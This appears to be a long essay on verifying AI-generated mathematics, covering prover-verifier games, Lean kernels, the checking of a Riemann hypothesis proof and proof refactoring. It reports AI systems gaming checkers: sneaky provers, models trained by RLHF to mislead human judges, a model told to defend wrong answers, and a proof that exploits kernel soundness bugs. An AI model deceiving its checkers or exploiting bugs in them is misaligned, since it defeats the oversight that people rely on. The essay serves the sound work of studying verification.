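Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that suit a small model also suit people. They hired 75 checkers, gave them 45 seconds per solution with no paper or calculator, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements.

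They first tested a prover trained only to get right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's summary, the checkers made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. With solutions from the helpful prover, the checkers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the prover was better at mathematics, and the checkers did as well with its solutions as they had with its original ones, whose style came from human-written mathematics.

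The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 checkers, who had a minute per solution and judged fewer of them correctly in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have made the checkers more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline.

Training the helpful prover to be legible improved its accuracy only about half as much as training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% with training for right answers alone.

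These results come from easy problems with known answers, models that are now old, and checkers in a hurry. A tidy layout helps a great deal when someone has 45 seconds, but it may help less when they have a week to check a two-hundred-step proof, and we can't tell from the experiment how much less.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable argument. Kim and Lee tried this by training a *solver* for correct answers only, freezing it, and then training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers.

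The solver got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right. Translation lowered this only to 56.9%, because the translator almost always kept the solver's answer. The researchers' version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but that probably exaggerates how much accuracy the older method loses. Their prover in that game had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they note may have hurt it badly. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also kept the solver's mistakes, so more than four in ten translations were arguments for a wrong answer.

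Other researchers work on proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models trained only on final answers often write invalid proofs. It instead trains a model to write prose proofs that a learned verifier accepts, and checks the hardest proofs more extensively to produce training data for a better verifier. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses a formal checker instead of a learned one, for logic problems stated in both English and symbols.

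### Training with several listeners

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMUL, a method that trains the reasoning trace itself. A *speaker* model writes a trace, and the researchers cut it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three *listener* models from different developers each continue the trace from every cut and give an answer. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's own answer, up to nine points. REMUL therefore uses something like Roytburg and colleagues' transfer test as a reward.

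The points depend on agreement, so a trace that leads every listener to the same wrong answer gets all nine. Training on agreement alone made the speaker less accurate, so Sivakumaran and colleagues added a separate stage that trains the model on correct answers without directly training the wording of the trace. These are the results for the speaker Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. An AI grader scored legibility using the method of Emmons and colleagues.

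| Training | Accuracy | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 94.7% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 91.1% |
| Agreement and correctness in one reward | 49.8% | 93.2% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 94.1% |

Training for correct answers made the traces slightly less legible, though the drop was far smaller than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. REMUL kept most of the accuracy gain and raised legibility by about one point, though legibility fell slightly on one of the four sets, a collection of logic questions. One point is small, given that changing the grader moved one model's score by three points in Emmons and colleagues' study. No human readers took part. The traces became a little more faithful by one measure. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint about 2.5 percentage points more often.

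The variety of listeners seems to have mattered, since most of the gains disappeared when the researchers used a single randomly chosen listener for each trace. Testing a written argument on several different weaker models might therefore work better than testing it on one.

### A ledger of claims for a long proof

When an argument is research-length, people need to keep track of the steps while they are still looking for a proof. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) describes one such project. Kac's walk scrambles a rotation in n dimensions. Each move picks two of the n coordinates at random and rotates the plane they define by a random angle. Liu, a statistician, wanted to know how many moves it takes to get close to a completely random rotation. The new proof improves the best earlier bound from order n² log n to order n².

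Liu supplied the problem, the source papers and the overall strategy, and decided which claims to keep. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the searching over about three days, and repairs took another day. Several AI agents worked in parallel on small subproblems, while others looked for faults. The system kept a ledger of the claims in the proof and a map of their dependencies.

The agents searched for counterexamples to each proposed shortcut before relying on it, and this eliminated several claims that were too strong to be true. Such a search would also catch a false generalization of a step in the √2 proof, which uses the fact that if 2 divides the square of an integer, 2 divides the integer. This does not hold for every number in place of 2, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. Someone who assumed that it did could use the same proof to conclude that √4 is not a fraction,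 when it is 2. Trying a few small numbers takes seconds and can save a checker from reading pages that depend on a false claim.

The paper ends with a table that lists each stage of the proof, what it directly uses and where to find it. The row for the upper bound on the number of moves lists five inputs, which rest on some 80 pages of argument. The row for the lower bound lists only one, based on the idea that a rotation in n dimensions has n(n−1)/2 degrees of freedom and each move adds one random angle, so with fewer moves the walk can't cover the whole space. A reader can see from the table that an error in the 80 pages wouldn't affect the lower bound.

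Liu checked the statement of the theorem, the overall structure, the main reductions and the chain of dependencies, but had not finished checking several technical derivations line by line. A collaborator ran two further audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu treated agreement between AI systems as a reason to look further, not as proof. He calls the paper a preliminary report. In Lamport's terms, a person has read the upper levels of the proof but only part of the lower ones, so an error lower down could still invalidate the upper bound.

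### How fluent prose misleads

The planted gap in the √2 proof is the missing justification for "But m and n cannot both be even". That sentence sounds like a reminder of something the reader already knows, and in a familiar proof people tend to accept it without checking. Words such as "clearly", "similarly" and "it follows that" can have the same effect. Language models write such phrases fluently whether or not the step behind them exists.

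Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of rewarding answers that people are likely to approve of. They gave participants between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. Although the developers had not asked for deception, the training made the model better at convincing people without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

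An AI checker is vulnerable to the same problem. In another version of their game, Kirchner and colleagues removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They ran each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were right, and by then it was earning its scores mostly with wrong solutions. Some verifiers became resistant after several rounds of training on these failures, but this training required known answers, which nobody has for a new research problem.

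Even without special training, a model can sometimes argue a weaker one into accepting a mistake. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs. Haiku's *catch rate*, the share of wrong arguments it rejected, therefore fell from 94% to 91%. A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this test, so a catch rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of right arguments that the checker rejects. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses a similar exchange between two models, offers no formal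 guarantee that the verifier will catch a persuasive error.

Repeating the check can help. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) notes that errors in hard proofs are often plausible, and that only some attempts at checking find the critical flaw. Its pipeline checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each check has a 40% chance of catching a given flaw and the checks are independent, eight checks will catch it 98% of the time. But if each check also rejects 5% of sound proofs, eight will reject about a third of them. Checks by the same model are also unlikely to be fully independent, so a gap mistaken for a harmless reminder in one check may be missed in the other seven too.

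## Having a computer check a formal proof

In a formal proof, the author has to give every reason in code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one against fixed rules, so a missing reason can't be mistaken for a harmless omission. The kernel checks the ten-millionth step by the same rules as the first, so the p^n formula doesn't apply to a proof it has accepted, however long the proof is. The remaining doubts are about what the code proves and whether the kernel works.

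### How Lean checks a step

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a very small theorem:

```lean
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The formal statement is 2 = 2. The Lean code has `sorry` in place of a proof, a placeholder that works for any statement. Authors use `sorry` to sketch a long proof and fill in the parts later. Replacing it with `rfl`, which proves that two sides of an equation are equal when they are the same by definition, completes the proof.

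Most steps use something already established. Premise P3 in the structured proof about √2 was that if the square of an integer is even, the integer is even. In Lean, where ℤ stands for the integers, a step that uses P3 looks like this:

```lean
theorem m_is_even (m : ℤ)
    (P3 : ∀ k : ℤ, Even (k^2) → Even k)
    (h : Even (m^2)) : Even m :=
  P3 m h
```

Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. P3 is such a function. It takes an integer k and a proof that k² is even, and returns a proof that k is even. The last line gives P3 the integer m and the proof h that m² is even. The kernel checks that h proves what P3 requires, and that the result proves the claim "m is even". If h proved that m³ is even instead, the kernel would reject the line.

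The checker would also reject the √2 proof with the planted gap. The step "But m and n cannot both be even" needs a function that takes proofs that m and n are even and returns a contradiction, and the writer can't supply one without first assuming that m/n is in lowest terms.

People rarely spell out every step like this. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof and pass the result to the kernel. The `norm_num` in the bathroom example is one. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it shouldn't be able to get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

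The reasoning has to start somewhere. Besides its built-in rules, Lean has three standard *axioms*, which it accepts without proof:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups objects together, as 1/2 and 2/4 belong to the same fraction, members of a group count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection isn't empty, a proof may pick a member without saying which.

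The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on. It also exposes unfinished proofs, because `sorry` appears in the list as an axiom.

Most authors build on Mathlib rather than start from the axioms. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A formal version of Thomas Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read, so people need some other way to decide whether to trust it.

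### Four questions about a formal proof

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people would state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement, without changed definitions or extra axioms?
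4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a reader, as the bathroom problem showed. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as *malicious* ones, which are written to trick the user or the checker. This is a sensible precaution even if the model didn't aim to trick anyone, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might find a loophole instead of a proof.

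### Reading the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. If n is at least 3, no such a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives an attempt to state it that is equivalent to this one:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The code compiles, but the statement is false. The symbol ℕ stands for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 fixes it. Compiling a statement shows only that it is grammatical. Anyone who tried to prove this statement would have found the error, because no proof of it could compile.

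A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the repaired version is also meant to say that c is the largest of the three numbers, but someone types a > c instead of a < c. The statement is now trivially true, because aⁿ alone is bigger than cⁿ. Lean and every kernel would accept a short, valid proof of it, but that proof would not help establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

A person has less to read to rule this out when more of the definitions are already in Mathlib, where human experts review them. The first two rows below use Buzzard's figures.

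| Statement | Code to read beyond Mathlib | What it defines |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines | Basic notions of the subject, such as the cycle class map |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | The groups on the list, including most of the "sporadic" ones |
| Riemann hypothesis | None | Mathlib already contains the statement, which is one line long |

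The Hodge code only states the conjecture, which is still open. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, and the AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but only the about 5,600 lines of definitions affect the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

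A successful proof is evidence that the code defines the groups correctly. If the code defined one wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But a successful proof can't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a list that includes too much or a definition of "simple" that wrongly excludes some groups.

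Reading a statement takes much less skill than writing a proof. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about 10 hours of classes were enough preparation to check confidently that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. Taylor had little programming experience and was, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student in the class. But an outsider would also have to learn exactly what the theorem should state, which an author already knows.

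A reader should also check that the code states the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. Buzzard puts the share with code at around 45%, which would be about 325 papers, but later gives the number as 290, or 40%, without explaining the difference. In around 38 of the papers with code, roughly one in eight on either count, the code doesn't state the main theorem.

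One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main results, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. He sees no reason to expect the other papers to fail the four tests, but for many of them nobody had yet run all four.

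Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

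They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so a program might still translate a particular paper faithfully, but no program can guarantee a faithful translation every time.

### Compiling the code

Compiling turns the source code into proofs that the kernel can check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, but Buzzard's own computer soon ran out of memory when compiling it. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

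Anyone who compiles someone else's proof should do it in a *sandbox*, an environment that the code can't get out of. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that building a project can run any program its author put there, and Buzzard notes that AI-generated code could in theory delete all the user's files.

A proof that compiled last year may also fail today, because Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on an AI-written website's review of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, using Buzzard's questions. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release. Of the site's 25 sets of instructions for rerunning the checks, 24 didn't specify which version of Lean to use. A Lean project can avoid this problem by recording the exact versions of Lean and the libraries it uses, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains.

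The same audit suggests that problems are most likely to be in how a page describes what was proved. After the two repairs, six kernels accepted all 26 files. But thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and the AI agents that read the pages flagged twenty more for later review. In most of those twenty, the file proved something about its own simplified definition, while the page described the real thing. The audit covered only one site and its readers were AI, so the numbers may not apply to other projects.

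### Comparing the theorem and listing its axioms

A reader who has approved a statement still needs to know that the code proves that statement and not one that only looks the same. An author could redefine addition somewhere in a million lines of code so that a theorem reading "2 + 2 = 5" is true. Sonny built seven tiny files to demonstrate such tricks in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, and all seven compiled. Three relied on misleading definitions or types. Every kernel accepted them, and only reading the definitions exposed them. In two others, an extra axiom or a placeholder revealed the trick. Another skipped the kernel, so it failed only when a separate program replayed the proof.

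A tool called `comparator` guards against swapped definitions. Someone other than the proof's author writes a *challenge file*, which contains the statement with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof and imports only trusted code, such as Mathlib. `comparator` then checks that the submitted theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on match those in the challenge file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It doesn't detect mistakes in the challenge file itself.

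*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why the axiom list matters. The firm found that Lean produced two different results when extracting a one-character piece of text from an extremely distant position. The result was empty under Lean's logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole original text. The firm used this to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, and the firm used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

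Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks beside this "proof". But `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom besides the standard three. It came from `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts its output as correct, so a proof that uses it depends on Lean's entire compiler as well as the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

An extra entry can be harmless. In the audit of the 26 files, `Classical.choice` was newly listed under eight theorems, although nobody had changed the files. The new release of Lean had produced a different proof of a minor fact about equality. Most mathematicians accept `Classical.choice`, so the change mattered only because the site's maintainers had promised to do without it.

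### The check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or *modules*, with no conventional paper. Alpöge said a full write-up for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (新智元, 2026).

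The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Mathlib already had a statement of it, shown here with a comment on each part:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is 0 at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
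    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- the real part of s is 1/2
```

The details that were wrong in the Fermat statement are correct in this one. Because ℕ starts at 0, the code has n + 1 where a textbook might have n, so the excluded values correctly begin at −2. Zeta has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. Lean would round 1/2 down to 0 if it were dividing natural numbers, but a real part is a real number, so here 1/2 means a half.

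Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the other checks and published the results that day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The five main theorems, which include the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, and found no differences, which rules out a doctored definition in the library.

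To compare the statements, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that `comparator` and a mode of the checker con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.

For the last question, Sutherland exported the proof as a single 61.6-gigabyte file. The export contains only data, so it can't run hidden code or tamper with a checker. Two independently written kernels, nanoda and con-leche, accepted all of it. nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads to check 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems). Lean's own kernel and another checker, lean4lean, accepted every compiled module.

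A few entries in the log could alarm someone reading it quickly. lean4lean stopped on five modules because they exceeded its default step limit, and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copy of con-leche that came with the latest Lean release did not check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition used there, but a newer copy did. Neither checker found anything wrong in these cases, and a useful report has to distinguish a proof that a checker rejected from one it could not finish checking.

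The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, with the same results. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines and identical theorem statements. Six kernels accepted it after five hours on Waterloo's computers. None of these checks explains why the proof works, and mathematicians are still working that out.

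新智元 reports that Sutherland also combined the proof with a separate formalization of a 1984 theorem by Guy Robin to get a consequence that doesn't mention the zeta function: for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.78. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, which is about 107 over the limit. Someone who couldn't judge Mathlib's definition of zeta could still judge this statement.

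新智元 also points out that Claude was involved at nearly every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used it to run their checks. This would be a serious weakness in a prose proof, where the result would depend on Claude's opinion. But Claude did not write nanoda or Lean's own kernel, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and run the comparison again.

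### Bugs in the kernel

All of this depends on kernels that reject bad proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof.

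Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). For certain complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. Any unused part of the original definition disappeared from this version, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and from that to a proof of anything. A bug that lets a false theorem through is called a *soundness bug*.

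nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug elsewhere, and the disproof exploited both. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix for their own kernel an hour after they received the report.

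The bug could get past even `comparator`, according to the release note for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). `comparator` could stop a different soundness bug, fixed six days earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped find that one, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

An author is unlikely to run into the Collatz bug by accident. Lean's ordinary interface catches the invalid expression, so the attack has to use special code that sends a definition directly to the kernel. AI models could write such code, but Joachim Breitner, who helps develop Lean and created con-leche, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

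The episode raised doubts about whether a second kernel is worth having. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist associated with the rival system Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared keeping a second kernel to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

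Two days later, de Moura reported something close to a counterexample. An OpenAI researcher had used a specialized AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one it found. Nobody had believed a proof that relied on these mistakes, so Paulson's remark may still be literally true. But they show that the two kernels often fail in different places. An attack is much harder when it needs a separate flaw in each of several kernels, provided that the people checking the proof keep all of them up to date.

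### Kernels with proofs of their own

The number of independent checkers has grown quickly since then, and Breitner counted 36 in December 2026. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and that a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs them all on a project.

Two of the four, con-leche and con-ron, are backed by formal proofs. The proof for con-leche shows that whatever the program accepts has a *model* in set theory, which means that every object in the code can be interpreted as a set so that all the accepted theorems are true of those sets. Since no set makes a contradiction true, con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. con-leche is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

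The guarantee holds only if set theory contains no contradiction. It covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program, or the supporting software the program runs on. To reduce the risk from faults there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same fault is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so it is worth running both checkers.

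The verification is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, though this seems unlikely to have happened by accident because the known exploits are so contrived. Mario Carneiro's separate project to verify lean4lean should eventually provide another safeguard.

Even a perfect kernel would be no use if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Most mathematicians learn to base mathematics on set theory, while Lean uses type theory, which classifies every object and makes paradoxical definitions ungrammatical. Hales takes some reassurance from a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation assumes that certain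 very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist, which ZFC can't prove.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove a closer connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Of all statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean's logic can prove exactly the ones that ZFC can prove with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Robin's inequality can be written as such a statement, so anyone who trusts that version of set theory has no extra reason to worry about the logic behind the Riemann proof. This result doesn't rule out a bug in a kernel.

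Size may be the more practical problem. One project de Moura lists, a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, already has over 50 million lines, and members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of more than a billion. The external kernels currently work from a complete export of a project, and de Moura says this won't scale to such sizes. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and checkers that recheck only the parts that have changed.

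## Turning a computer-checked proof into one people can follow

A kernel can check 17 million lines of Lean in minutes, but nobody could read that much code and understand it. Even a short formal proof can be hard to follow, because its author only had to make it pass the kernel's check.

Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026) describe working from such code in *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*. They gave three theorems, stated in ordinary language, to AxiomProver, an AI system from Axiom Math, the company where Ono and Zhang work. It returned complete Lean proofs. The code spelled out all the bookkeeping, such as converting a value from one type to another, checking side conditions and splitting into cases. The `ℚ` in the bathroom calculation, which told Lean to treat 10 as a fraction, is an example. A mathematician writing for colleagues leaves out most of this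 bookkeeping. The code also used whichever results and tactics were convenient in the library, and these don't always give the clearest proof.

### How much AI-written proofs repeat themselves

Formal proofs can also be repetitive. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured repetition in 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with Mathlib. It measured the full proofs that the kernel checks, after Lean has expanded every tactic.

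An author can shorten a repetitive proof by proving a repeated piece once, naming it, and citing the name. Suppose a proof has 10 steps that occur once, and two different 20-step pieces that occur three times each. Written out in full, it has 130 steps. A named piece takes 24 steps instead of 60, because the author proves it in 20 steps, names it in one, and cites it in one step for each of its three uses. Naming one piece shortens the proof to 94 steps, and naming both shortens it to 58.

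Aryal measures these savings in bits, where one bit means halving the length. In the example, the available compression is log₂(130/58), or about 1.16 bits. An author who names only one piece gets log₂(130/94), or about 0.47 bits, which is 40% of what was available. Aryal calls this percentage the *realized* share and calculates it for a whole collection by adding up the bits over all its proofs. Named claims that save nothing don't count against the author in this measure.

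| Collection | All proofs | Proofs that use no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Two human-written research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| Math Inc.'s AI-written proof about sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The last column leaves out proofs that call tactics such as `omega`, which settles questions about whole-number arithmetic. These tactics add long, repetitive justifications to the proof that the kernel checks. A reader of the source code sees only the tactic's name, and no author could name any part of the justification. The comparison of 55% against 86% is therefore fairer for judging how readable the code is.

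This gap can't explain much of the difficulty people have following the proofs. Better reuse would make the average OpenAI proof only about 5% smaller, and only about 1% of the proofs would shrink by half or more. The measure also counts only exact repeats within one proof, so it doesn't count cases where an author proves the same fact separately for 3, 5 and 7 instead of proving a general lemma.

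Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their named intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Nearly all the excess length comes from claims that the proof uses exactly once. Such claims waste space, but they may not bother a reader. Lamport's structured proofs name every step, including the many that only one later step uses, and people looking for errors preferred these proofs.

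### What AI proofs cite

Besides being repetitive, AI proofs tend to rely on different facts from human ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only Euclid's starting points and the propositions already proved. The models wrote in prose, not Lean. The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

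About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions, postulates and "common notions", such as the rule that equals added to equals are equal, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The earlier propositions cited in the AI proofs also tended to be further back in the book. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Human authors more often cite the latest result that suffices.

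The style was consistent across runs of Claude Opus 4.6. To compare two proofs, the researchers divided the number of citations the proofs shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged about 0.68 between runs, but only about 0.37 between those runs and Heath.

Part of the difference comes from how much each writer spells out. The researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves a common notion unstated. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same argument as the human proof but cited at a different level of detail, and about 27% used a different argument.

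Proving everything from the postulates could help a checker who trusts nothing else, but it makes a proof harder for an expert to follow, because citing a familiar theorem can replace a page of reasoning the expert already knows. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for Heath's.

### Shortening the code and splitting it into lemmas

The simplest way to improve a formal proof is to shorten it. According to Aryal, the tool ProofOptimizer more than halves the length of proofs of competition problems. Shortening is safe, because Lean can check the new version against the same formal statement. But it doesn't always help readers. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-Refactor* that a tool rewarded for shorter proofs may do better by *golfing*, or writing code in as few characters as possible, than by adding a lemma that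 shows how the argument works.

They use a small theorem to show how their own tool starts. The intersection of two sets, written A ∩ B, contains everything that belongs to both, so the order of the sets doesn't matter. A model might prove it like this:

```lean
theorem inter_swap (A B : Set ℕ) : A ∩ B = B ∩ A := by
  apply Set.Subset.antisymm
  · intro x hx
    obtain ⟨h1, h2⟩ := hx
    exact ⟨h2, h1⟩
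  · intro x hx
    obtain ⟨h1, h2⟩ := hx
    exact ⟨h2, h1⟩
```

The two blocks that start with a dot are identical. The first shows that anything in A ∩ B is in B ∩ A, and the second shows the reverse. One lemma covers both:

```lean
theorem swap_sides (A B : Set ℕ) : A ∩ B ⊆ B ∩ A := by
  intro x hx
  obtain ⟨h1, h2⟩ := hx
  exact ⟨h2, h1⟩

theorem inter_swap (A B : Set ℕ) : A ∩ B = B ∩ A :=
  Set.Subset.antisymm (swap_sides A B) (swap_sides B A)
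```

This version is barely shorter, but a reader can now see the idea, which is to use the same fact twice with the sets swapped. Proof-Refactor makes changes like this in four phases. Each phase runs in a new Claude Code session that receives only the Lean file from the previous phase.

1. A second AI model reads the proof and suggests pieces worth separating. The agent turns each piece into a temporary theorem.
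2. The agent groups similar pieces, searches Mathlib for related results, and asks the second model to design general lemmas that could replace them.
3. The agent proves the new lemmas, using the original code as a guide.
4. The agent rewrites the original proof to use the lemmas, deletes the temporary theorems and adds comments.

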